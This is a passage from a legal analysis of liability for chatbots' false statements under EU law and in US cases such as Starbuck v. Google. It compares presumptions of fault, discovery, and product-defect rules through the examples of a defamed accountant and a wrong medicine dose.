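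- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

The second condition excluded irrelevant breaches. For example, the Commission did not think that a company's failure to register its system with an authority could plausibly have influenced what the system produced. But if a company had carelessly let a system operate outside its intended area, and the damage occurred there, a court could have linked the damage to that failure.

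For high-risk systems, a claimant suing the manufacturer had to prove a breach of at least one of five requirements in the AI Act, which covered training data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and prompt correction of a system that broke the rules. Even then, the company could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. This gave companies a reason to keep good records and disclose them.

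For all other AI systems, the presumption applied only if the court considered it "excessively difficult" for the claimant to prove the link. Cristina Frattone's *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) criticises this wording as too vague for a law meant to make national rules more alike. The draft also protected most private users. A father who asked a chatbot about his daughter's medicine would have faced the presumption only if he had interfered with how the system worked, or had failed to set its operating conditions when he could and should have.

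The manufacturer could rebut the presumption. Suppose a court found that it had carelessly released its chatbot without a filter to catch invented criminal convictions. The manufacturer could still win by showing that the filter would have missed the false statement at issue.

### The accountant's claim under the draft

The accountant's problem is that an ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act.

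| What she needs | If the chatbot were high-risk | If it is an ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The company's documents | A court could order disclosure if her claim was plausible | No right to disclosure under the draft |
| The company's fault | She proves one of the five breaches, unless the company disobeys a disclosure order | She proves the breach of some other duty that protects her reputation |
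| The link from fault to false sentence | Presumed, unless she could reasonably prove it herself | Presumed only if proof would be excessively difficult |
| The link from false sentence to lost work | She proves it | She proves it |

Her first difficulty is getting the company's test results. Without Article 3 she would have to rely on national procedure, and national courts may side with the company. Frattone cites a 2014 decision in which the Bundesgerichtshof let a German credit-scoring company keep its formula secret.

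Next, she would have to identify a duty that the company had breached. The AI Act's accuracy requirement for high-risk systems would not apply, and Wachter and colleagues found no general duty in EU law to make a model truthful. She could rely on the ordinary national duty to take reasonable care, but she would have to persuade a judge, without the company's documents, that reasonable care required a safeguard against invented convictions.

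If she managed that, Article 4 would help her, but she would hardly need its presumption by then. Models are opaque enough that a court might well find the causal link excessively difficult to prove, and she would not have had to explain how the model works. But if a company carelessly left out a safeguard against invented convictions and its chatbot then invented one, most judges would probably see the connection anyway. She would still have to prove that the business owner hired someone else because of what he read.

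Under the 2023 proposal by Panagopoulou and colleagues, the manufacturer would be responsible "in case of doubt". The draft stopped well short of that, since according to the Commission's explanation of Article 4, fault "has to be proven by the claimant".

### When a person acts on the answer

The accountant might not have been able to rely on Article 4. Recital 15, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read an EU law, excluded damage caused by a human assessment followed by a human act, where the AI system "only provided information or advice". The Commission reasoned that in such cases an injured person can trace the damage to somebody's decision, so proving causation is no harder than it would be without AI.

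A false statement usually does harm because somebody believes it and acts on it. The business owner read the chatbot's answer and decided to hire someone else, and the man with the medicine read a dose and decided to take it. The accountant could argue that her reputation suffered as soon as the owner believed the accusation, before he decided anything, but that argument would not easily cover her lost income.

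Frattone thinks the recital greatly weakened the draft, because people often rely on an AI system's assessment without examining it. She suggests courts could have used the EU Court of Justice's *Schufa* ruling on credit scores to read the recital narrowly. On that reading, a human assessment would not count as the cause of the damage if the AI's information had substantially shaped that assessment. The business owner had no other source for the supposed conviction, so the accountant would have had a good argument that this exception applied.

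Much depended on the recital. Suppose instead that she applies for a job and the employer uses an AI tool sold for screening applicants, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. If the tool invents a conviction and rejects her automatically, she can use both articles. If it reports the same conviction to a manager who then rejects her, the manufacturer can cite recital 15, even though the false statement and the lost job are the same.

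### Why the Commission did not reverse the burden

The Commission's stated reason was that businesses gave "negative feedback" when it consulted them on stronger measures, including a reversed burden of proof. The Commission also said that a reversal would expose companies to higher liability risks, which might hamper innovation and discourage people from adopting AI.

The European Commission's public consultation, which ran from October 2021 to January 2022, drew 233 responses. Members of the public, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported easing the burden of proof, and supported strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate. Many of them, especially smaller companies, accepted some easing of the burden but warned against shifting it completely.

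The Commission chose a two-stage compromise. It would begin with the disclosure rules and presumptions, which it called the "least interventionist tool". Five years after the deadline for national laws, it would review whether some AI systems needed strict liability.

These responses are good evidence of what each group wanted, but they cannot establish that a reversal would have slowed innovation. In its draft, the Commission acknowledged that some countries already reverse the burden of proof in fault-based claims and allowed them to continue, but it did not compare how companies had fared in those countries.

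### How the draft ended

The EU's institutions set the draft aside until they had agreed on the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission updated the draft to match the wording of the final Act. Two months later the Parliament's research service published a further impact assessment at the legal affairs committee's request. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, the study criticised the Commission for not analysing the policy options thoroughly enough and recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI, which would include ordinary chatbots. The European Parliament notes that the study also recommended replacing the directive with a regulation on liability for all software. A regulation would apply directly in every member state, without each country having to write its own law as a directive requires.

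The Commission instead adopted a work programme on 11 February 2025 that listed the draft for withdrawal. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the reason given in the annex, "No foreseeable agreement", and the Commission's promise to assess whether to try another proposal or approach. The announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. Frattone thinks American opposition may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

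Euronews (2025) reported that Axel Voss, the German centre-right member steering the draft directive through the Parliament, objected to dropping it. The European Consumer Organisation, the Mozilla Foundation and other groups wrote to the Commission in April to ask for new liability rules. But in May the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and urged the legal affairs committee to reject it.

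Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the withdrawal that summer. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* reports her argument that the directive would have produced different rules in different countries. She had a point, since the draft left the meaning of fault to national law and let each country be more generous to injured people. But withdrawing it left 27 sets of national rules without even a common minimum. Frattone concludes that injured people lost more than businesses did, because even under the draft a company would have needed local lawyers in every country.

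The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it on 6 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). The Parliament could have challenged the decision before the EU Court of Justice, though Frattone expected the Court to uphold the withdrawal if the Commission had adequately justified it. On 3 December, the legal affairs committee voted by an overwhelming majority not to sue. *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the centre-right firmly opposed a lawsuit, while progressive members gave way to avoid damaging their case in a different lawsuit. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how many members still wanted the directive.

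Calls for a replacement returned in 2026. Members of the Parliament asked the Commission in writing to revive the directive, and Soares reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, who argued for new EU rules and said it is difficult to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI system. By late October the Commission had not produced a new draft. Virkkunen had said that new rules were unlikely until the AI Act was fully in force, and the last of its high-risk duties now apply only from August 2028.

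### *Starbuck v. Google*

American law has no equivalent of Article 4, but a claimant whose lawsuit survives the company's first attempt to have it dismissed can normally use discovery to get evidence from the company, and her lawyers can question its staff under oath. Discovery does not depend on whether a regulator has classed the AI system as high-risk. A Delaware lawsuit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, shows how little a claimant may need to reach discovery.

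Robert Starbuck sued Google for $15 million on 22 October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. In his complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), he accused the company of spreading "radioactive lies" about him for nearly two years. By his account, he discovered in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist and, when asked, would give arguments for executing him. He complained publicly on X and exchanged emails with a Google employee, who wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.

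Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The lawsuit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI allegedly produced after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October. They included invented accusations of sexual assault, a conviction for assault and a shooting. He also alleges that the AI cited sources that did not exist. Google did not argue that any of the statements were true.

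A Google spokesman said that most of Starbuck's claims concerned errors in Bard that the company had dealt with in 2023. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) also describes the case as being about Bard, but Starbuck seeks damages for the 22 later statements, and the Bard statements are only background. Google said in court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named one person who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

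On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, a Delaware court assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether success is possible, not whether it is probable. Federal courts require somewhat more, because a claim there must be plausible. All three of Google's arguments failed because of Delaware's low threshold.

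Google first argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the statements. He replied that two people had asked him about accusations they had seen. He also alleged that Google's AI had generated an admission that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google responded that he could hardly call its AI unreliable and then rely on its output. The admission is very weak evidence, because a model can generate a false user count as easily as a false report of a conviction. Judge Adams accepted it as sufficient because it was possible, without finding it convincing.

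Google also relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which warnings had helped defeat the claim. Judge Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled after discovery, when it knew what the reader had seen and whether he had believed it. She had no evidence of which warnings Google had shown to whom. Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, so the reader's disbelief, which damaged Walters's case, might matter less in Starbuck's.

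The second dispute was about actual malice, which Starbuck must prove because both sides treat him as a public figure. He has to show that the particular people at Google responsible for the statements knew they were false or were reckless about whether they were. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the false output in advance, whereas Starbuck had written to Google twice. Judge Adams had not seen the letters, but thought it possible that they identified the same 22 statements, that they reached the people in charge of the AI's output, and that those people did nothing. She also let him rely, for now, on the AI's alleged admission that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people like him.

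Google's last argument was that Starbuck had not alleged a sufficient loss. It wanted the court to apply the law of Tennessee, where he lives, which does not presume damage in defamation cases. The judge found that his alleged fear of an attack on himself or his family was enough under Tennessee law, so she did not have to choose between the two states' laws.

The decision leaves the difficult questions open, including whether an AI system's output can be defamatory, which Google accepted only for the purposes of its motion. Starbuck still has to show who received the 22 statements, what his letters said and who at Google read them. He must then prove actual malice, and the court must decide what effect Google's warnings had. The ruling is therefore good evidence that a claimant can get access to Google's files, but it gives little indication of who will win.

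Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a similar case got this far in September, when a federal judge in Illinois let part of it proceed. James Keene, an author, alleges that Google's AI Overviews kept making false claims about him, including that he was serving a life sentence, long after he complained.

### Discovery instead of a presumption

The accountant would probably survive a motion to dismiss in Delaware. She can name a reader, describe the accusation and say that she lost work. As a private person, she would not have to allege actual malice. She could then obtain through discovery the internal documents that she could not have obtained under Article 3, because the chatbot was not high-risk.

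It could also help with a problem that the EU draft did not address. In an American lawsuit, the parties can make outside witnesses testify, so her lawyers and the company's could both question the business owner under oath about why he hired someone else. Starbuck's lawyer conceded at the hearing that someone would have to identify and question the two people who had approached him, and that this would probably be a problem for his side.

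A claimant needs money or a willing lawyer to get that far. Article 3 would have let some claimants see the evidence before deciding whether to sue, whereas the accountant would normally have to sue first and find out later whether she had a case. Companies face costs too. Volokh and Bambauer's *Can AI Libel You?* calls Delaware's rules on what a complaint must contain unusually permissive, and discusses whether such lawsuits could bring a wave of costly litigation against AI companies. A company might settle a weak claim because searching its records would cost more, so discovery can lead companies to pay when they were not at fault, even though the claimant formally has the burden of proof.

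Some claimants never reach discovery in court because their disputes go to arbitration. Microsoft's Bing merged the biography of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with that of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. When the educator sued, a federal court sent the dispute to private arbitration in October 2024, as Quinn Emanuel explains. Arbitration depends on an agreement, so the accountant would have a good objection to it if she had never accepted the company's terms. The man with the medicine probably accepted them when he signed up for the chatbot.

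The earlier example of 100 complaints allows a rough comparison between discovery and a presumption of fault. The company was careless in 40 cases, but documents revealed this in only 10, so 30 deserving claimants got nothing. If discovery revealed carelessness in 25 cases instead, 15 deserving claimants would still get nothing, but leaving settlements aside, the company would not pay in any case where it had been careful. A presumption of fault against a company with good records also produced 15 mistakes, but those were payments by a careful company. On those figures, discovery produces as many mistakes as the presumption if it exposes 25 of the 40 careless cases, and fewer if it exposes more.

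Whether discovery can prove fault depends on what the company wrote down. Discovery works well if the company tested for false accusations, found many and released the model anyway. If the company never tested, the injured person has no test records with which to prove that it was careless. Under a presumption of fault, the company would have to prove that it was careful, and it would lack the records to do so.

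## Is a false statement a product defect, and is lost reputation covered?

A company's records of its own care matter much less under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not at fault. A chatbot's terms of use cannot exclude this liability. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. The man who took the overdose may be able to claim under these rules, but the accountant cannot, because the directive does not cover harm to reputation or purely financial loss.

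### Chatbots as products

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists software as a product, and the recitals give AI systems as an example. Software counts whether it runs on the customer's phone or on the company's servers. A provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer, and so does a business that puts its own name on the product. A pharmacy that offered another company's chatbot under its own brand could therefore be liable as if it had built the chatbot.

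A free chatbot is covered if a company offers it in the course of business. Open-source software is exempt only if it is developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. Developers who collect users' personal data instead of money will usually lose the exemption, unless they use the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

### A closed list of damage

Article 6 limits compensation to three types of damage:

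- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and things used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

A person who suffers one of these can claim all resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Under recital 24, purely financial loss, an invasion of privacy or discrimination does not by itself give anyone a claim.

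The accountant lost a client but suffered no injury and no damage to her property or data, so she has no claim under the directive, however much income she lost. The man with the medicine could recover a week's lost wages because his injury caused the loss.

She might have a limited claim if the accusation made her ill. The illness would have to affect her general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. Anxiety that is less serious than this doesn't qualify, according to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a paper by legal scholars for an independent body that studies European law. If a doctor diagnosed depression, she could claim for her treatment and for the work she was too ill to do, but not for the client who had already gone elsewhere.

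Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, not companies. Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company that lost customers after a false AI summary, is suing Google for defamation under American law. The summary allegedly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The company is seeking at least $110 million, based on its own estimate. A European company in the same position could recover nothing under the directive, both because it is a company and because its loss is purely financial.

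| Loss after a false answer | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Hospital bills and lost wages after an overdose | Yes, if the claimant proves a defect and a causal link |
| Family photographs deleted by following a wrong instruction | Yes, on the same conditions |
| An accountant's lost client | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Savings lost on a false investment tip | No, for the same reason |
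| A company's cancelled contracts | No, because only natural persons can claim |

A member state cannot add reputation to this list when it implements the directive, because Article 3 forbids stricter rules as well as weaker ones. But the directive doesn't affect other kinds of liability, so a member state could still use its defamation law or its general law of civil wrongs to presume fault when an AI system defames someone.

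### What safety people may expect

Article 7 of the directive defines a defect by the safety the public at large may expect, so a user's experience does not determine whether a product is defective. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, by contrast, the judge considered how much one reader knew about ChatGPT's errors.

Warnings also carry less weight than they did in that case. Courts consider a product's labels and instructions, but under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer must also allow for foreseeable carelessness by users, such as a lapse of concentration. So the company could not defeat the claim merely by pointing to a notice that its chatbot makes mistakes.

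One wrong dose still does not prove a defect. The European Law Institute stresses that the public cannot expect absolute safety and that some software errors are largely unavoidable. The existence of a better product does not prove a defect either. If a rival chatbot gave dangerous doses half as often, the man could use that as evidence, but he would need more.

The EU's Court of Justice has not settled whether national courts may weigh the cost of a safety measure against its benefits, and what the man has to show depends partly on the answer. If they may, he could argue that having the chatbot look up doses in an official source would cost the company little and prevent serious injuries. This would resemble a negligence case, though he would not have to prove what anyone at the company knew. If courts may not weigh costs and benefits, he need only show that the risk existed and that people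 could reasonably expect a chatbot not to pose it.

Either way, he would not have to find the fault in the model. The institute reads Article 7 as being about how software behaves, so a claimant need not examine the code or compare it with a correct version. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

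One defence in Article 11 makes this liability less strict. The manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Since researchers and manufacturers know that chatbots invent facts, a company would struggle to prove this about wrong doses in general. It might have more success with a rare error that appeared only after an unusual sequence of questions.

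### Getting the company's evidence

Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive gives claimants a right to evidence about any product, including an ordinary chatbot. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have limited this right to high-risk systems. Once the man has sued and presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. Unlike the withdrawn draft, the Product Liability Directive does not create a right to see evidence before suing, though national law may.

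Under Recital 42, the company may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. For example, a court might order it to summarize earlier complaints about doses, if that was proportionate. Judges can restrict who sees trade secrets and can require technical material to be easy to understand. The company can also ask for evidence from the man, such as the rest of his conversation with the chatbot.

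The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill to implement the directive, estimates that disclosure will cost businesses only €26,000 in total. This assumes about 1,000 cases a year involving a request, each taking a company around 40 minutes. That seems far too little time to retrieve the test history of a language model, though it may be enough to find the inspection report for a simple appliance.

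### Five presumptions

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but creates five presumptions. The company can rebut all of them, though proof that it was careful is not enough.

| Provision | What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | How the company might rebut it in the dose case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(a) | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | Use other evidence to prove that the chatbot was safe enough |
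| Article 10(2)(b) | The claimant proves a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | Prove that the breach did not make answers about doses less safe |
| Article 10(2)(c) | The claimant proves that an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect | Prove that the user had asked for a fictional dose |
| Article 10(3) | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | Prove that another medicine caused the injury |
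| Article 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, the causal link or both | Dispute the difficulty, or prove that the chatbot was safe or that something else caused the injury |

The presumption that a product is defective if it breaks a safety rule may not help a claimant much against a general chatbot, because the AI Act's accuracy requirement covers only high-risk systems. It could help if the law required the company to keep logs and the product had no means of doing so, since recital 46 of the Product Liability Directive treats that as a breach.

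An obvious malfunction is easier to identify in a physical product, such as the directive's example of a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. The man could argue that no chatbot should ever recommend several times the safe dose. The company would reply that the chatbot worked normally and gave a clear but wrong answer. The European Law Institute says this presumption will help most where people can clearly tell correct from incorrect operation. A tenfold overdose might meet that test, but a dose slightly above the recommended limit probably would not.

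Article 10(4) may be the man's best option. He would have to explain why proof is excessively difficult, but he would not have to prove the difficulty or describe how the model works. He would also have to show that a defect was likely. An expert could ask the chatbot the same question several hundred times and record how often the answer was dangerous. If the tests made a defect 60% probable, Article 10(4) could let the court presume the defect, even in a country where he might otherwise lose because courts normally demand a higher probability.

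This still falls short of the 2023 proposal by Panagopoulou and colleagues. According to Recital 48, the rule is meant to avoid reversing the burden of proof. The man loses if the evidence leaves the court in doubt but does not make a defect likely.

The threshold may vary between countries. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that the Swedish and Finnish drafts had dropped the word "excessive", so a claimant there might only have to show that proof was difficult. Companies could object that this goes beyond what the directive allows.

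### The horseradish case

All these rules apply only if the wrong dose came from a product. Recital 13 excludes information, such as the contents of media files and e-books, from that term. The main ruling on the subject, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), concerned an error much like the chatbot's.

On 31 December 2016 an Austrian newspaper published a herbal expert's advice to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The correct time was two to five minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic skin reaction caused severe pain. She sued the publisher for compensation and lost in two courts. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice whether the newspaper was a defective product.

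The Court held that the incorrect advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. It treated the advice as a service and the printed newspaper as only its medium. The error did not concern how the newspaper was presented or used, so it was not a characteristic of the newspaper itself. The reader could still bring a fault-based claim if national law allowed one.

The Court was interpreting the old directive, which did not mention software. But the new directive's recital on information takes a similar position, and a chatbot's manufacturer will rely on the ruling.

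### Tool, service or information

The European Law Institute divides the problem into two parts. A court must first decide whether the chatbot is a product or a service, because the directive does not cover services as such. The institute compares a person who drives her own car with one who takes a taxi. The driver uses a product, while the passenger buys a service from a company that uses one. To decide who is using a piece of software, it proposes four questions:

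1. Who chose this software for the purpose?
2. Who decides when and how often to run it?
3. Who enters the questions or data?
4. Who is mainly responsible for checking the output?

The man chose the chatbot, decided when to use it and typed the question, and nobody else checked the answer before he read it. On this test, he was using a product. The institute gives a similar example, in which a woman uploads a photograph of her skin to an app and it tells her not to worry, although she has skin cancer. The institute would treat the app as a product. If a hospital had used similar software to examine her, the hospital would have been providing a service, but the developer could still be liable for the software as a product.

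The Hangzhou court decided that the AI application in its case was a service. An EU court that reached the same conclusion could still apply the directive in two ways. In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court of Justice allowed product liability for a defective fluid made at one Danish hospital and used in treatment at another run by the same authority. By analogy, a company that built its own model to provide a chatbot service could be liable as the model's manufacturer. Alternatively, the court could treat the phone app as the product and the chatbot service as one of its components. The institute doubts that the Court of Justice would accept either argument.

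The court must then decide whether the harmful answer was mere information. The institute returns to the horseradish recipe to explain the distinction. If a social media platform only displays a user's post with the wrong treatment time, it is in the same position as the newspaper. If the platform's AI writes a recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong, the AI's own operation has caused the injury and the platform is liable as the AI's manufacturer. The institute takes the same view if the AI writes nothing but was wrongly trained to select the post with the longest treatment time, even though other posts gave the correct one.

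A medical chatbot would therefore fall under the directive if it read a correct leaflet and generated the wrong dose, but not if it only displayed a leaflet with a misprint. The Munich court drew a comparable distinction under defamation law when it treated Google's AI overview as Google's own statement. Chatbots often combine quoted and generated text, so a claimant may need the company's logs to find out where the error arose.

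The institute's view is likely to influence courts, partly because, by its own account, its earlier drafts helped shape the directive. But the institute calls its answer on products and services tentative, and no court has to follow it.

### The arguments about generated answers

The manufacturer's best argument is that recital 13 excludes information and makes no exception for machine-generated information. The man was injured because he believed a sentence about a medicine, just as the newspaper's reader believed a sentence about horseradish. If a medical website had published the same dose, its publisher would not be strictly liable. It would be odd if liability depended on whether a person or a model wrote the words, especially if the user could not tell which.

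A broad reading of "product" could also turn arguments about facts into arguments about safety. Courts would have to decide whether a chatbot's advice on diet or exercise was false, disputed or only incomplete. Publishers are not strictly liable for such advice, and AI companies could ask for the same protection.

The man's best reply is that a chatbot's main function is to produce answers, so its tendency to invent doses is a characteristic of the product. The advice in *KRONE* was separate from the newspaper, which would have worked as before without the horseradish column.

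The wording of the directive also supports him. Recital 13 excludes the content of digital files, but the answer did not exist as content until the software generated it. According to the same recital, software can cause damage "through its execution". The directive also covers the supply of traffic data to a navigation system, though as a service connected to a product. This suggests that the directive can cover information when a product depends on it.

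The man's argument is much stronger for answers the model generated than for answers that only quote somebody else. If every answer counted as mere information, naming AI systems as products would mean little for chatbots, although it would still matter for AI that controls cars or machines. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on either kind of answer, and the German bill does not settle the matter, because its official explanation only repeats that information is not software.

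### When somebody acts on the answer

Even if the chatbot is a defective product, the company can argue that the man injured himself by taking the pills. Unlike the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, the Product Liability Directive does not exclude damage from mere advice, but it largely leaves national law to define causation. The European Law Institute expects courts in different countries to reach different results.

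The institute cites one solution from a 2020 study by Christiane Wendehorst and Yannic Duller, which proposed treating people's foreseeable reactions to software as part of how the software operates. For example, someone who asks how much medicine to take will foreseeably take the amount in the answer. If a court accepted this approach, the presumption in Article 10(3) would make causation fairly easy to establish, because an overdose is a typical result of a defect that makes software recommend excessive doses.

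The rules on shared blame treat users and third parties differently. A court may reduce the man's compensation if he was at fault, for instance because he ignored a leaflet in front of him. But under Article 13, a third party's actions cannot reduce the company's liability. In the earlier example of the father and daughter, the company would owe her the full €200,000, despite the father's 40% share of the fault. National law would determine whether the company could recover any of that from the father.

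### The position in the United States

American courts have already considered whether false statements in a book make it a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

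The judges distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. They saw a chart as a technical tool, like a compass, and a book as more like instructions for using a compass. They suggested that software that failed to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. A claimant could compare a chatbot that gives dosage information to the chart, while the manufacturer would compare it to the encyclopedia.

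Courts have recently moved towards treating chatbots, but not necessarily their statements, as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expression in it. An injured user would therefore do better to sue over a missing safeguard for medical questions than over the false statement.

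The European Law Institute describes two Californian cases that also concern design. In 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a defective or negligent design and for failing to warn users. That case was about social media, but it shows that a jury can treat an online service's design as a cause of injury. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide. Neither case depends on a false statement of fact, so neither establishes that a wrong dose stated by an AI is a product defect.

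The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate on 29 September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it might cover the accountant as well as the man with the medicine. She would still have to prove that a defect in the chatbot caused her loss. The bill was still pending in June 2026, according to the institute.

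### Which countries are ready

Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had implemented the Product Liability Directive by late summer, ahead of the 9 December 2026 deadline, although in June Faegre Drinker had seen no significant progress in Lithuania. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament adopted its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. At least four countries had therefore implemented the directive by early December, and others may have done so during the autumn.

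By 4 December, the government of Austria, where the horseradish case began, had still not sent parliament a bill to implement the directive. Its justice ministry had consulted on a draft until 12 November. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there normally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law.

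The old rules still apply to products that reached the market before 9 December 2026. A product that is substantially modified after that date, including by a software update, comes under the new rules. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen, and also creates, changes or increases a danger. An update that only made a chatbot more accurate might not qualify. If the man took his overdose in 2027 on the advice of a chatbot released in 2025, the company could argue that the old rules still apply. His lawyers would then have to show that the model behind the answer was a new product.

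## Can an assessment before release reduce false statements?

Product liability law compensates people after a chatbot has harmed them. The 2023 proposal also aims to prevent the harm by requiring an impact assessment before anyone activates an AI application. Panagopoulou and colleagues describe this duty in a single sentence and cite Article 5 of a Greek law as an example. That article is a weak precedent because it bound public bodies that used AI and did not require manufacturers to assess anything.

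### The Greek law

The Hellenic Republic's *Αναδυόμενες τεχνολογίες πληροφορικής και επικοινωνιών, ενίσχυση της ψηφιακής διακυβέρνησης και άλλες διατάξεις*, a law on new technologies and digital government usually cited as Law 4961/2022, appeared in the official gazette on 27 July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Article 5 covered public bodies that used AI to make or support decisions affecting people's rights. Before such a system began operating, the body had to prepare an "algorithmic impact assessment" that considered:

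- the purpose of the system and the public interest it served;
- its capabilities, technical features and operating parameters;
- the kinds of decisions it would make or support;
- the categories of data it would collect, process or produce;
- the risks to the rights, freedoms and legitimate interests of the people concerned;
- the expected benefit to society, set against possible harm to groups such as ethnic minorities or people with disabilities.

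The list did not include how often the system's output was false. A public body could have described the risk of error in a paragraph without asking the system any questions. The body had to announce that it had carried out an assessment but did not have to publish the assessment, and Article 5 did not require any authority to judge its quality.

Suppliers came under the law only through their contracts. When a public body invited bids to design or develop an AI system, Article 7 required it to include terms obliging the winning company to explain how the system worked, let the body study and improve it, and take suitable measures to comply with the law on matters such as privacy and discrimination. Private companies that used AI had some duties of their own, such as telling job applicants about systems that affected hiring, but Article 5 did not apply to them. A Greek ministry would therefore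 have needed an assessment if it had used a chatbot to choose an accountant, but nobody would have needed one for the chatbot that the business owner consulted.

Greece has since replaced these rules. On 16 July 2026 the Hellenic Parliament passed a law that implements the AI Act and repeals the whole chapter containing Article 5. OECD's *Νόμος 4961/2022*, an entry in a catalogue of national AI policies, gives the new law's number as 5321/2026. Public bodies must now file a declaration in a central register before they start using an AI system. The declaration covers the risks to people's rights, the system's classification under the AI Act and any general-purpose models it may use. The body no longer has to weigh the expected benefits against the risks. Bodies that already use AI have until 31 December 2026 to file.

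### The AI Act before release

Panagopoulou and colleagues also thought that the draft AI Act largely adopted their model, because it gave the software's designer much of the responsibility and stressed forethought during design. This was a fair description of the duties before release for high-risk systems. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 would have required their manufacturers to manage foreseeable risks and to check before release that the systems met the legal requirements. But the draft did not list ordinary chatbots as a high-risk use, so their manufacturers would mainly have had to make sure that users knew they were dealing with a machine.

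Amendments proposed after ChatGPT's release came closer to the 2023 proposal for an assessment before release. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) describes two of them. National governments wanted general-purpose systems that might serve a high-risk use to meet the high-risk rules, unless the manufacturer excluded all such uses in good faith in its instructions. The European Parliament wanted makers of "foundation models", the large models behind chatbots, to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks and document those they could not reduce. False accusations are a foreseeable risk of any large language model, so the Parliament's version could have required a similar assessment.

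The final Act is narrower. Under Article 9, the manufacturer of a high-risk system must identify and address foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. This testing comes close to what an assessment of false statements needs. Article 43 requires a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most listed uses, including recruitment, the manufacturer carries out this check itself, without outside approval.

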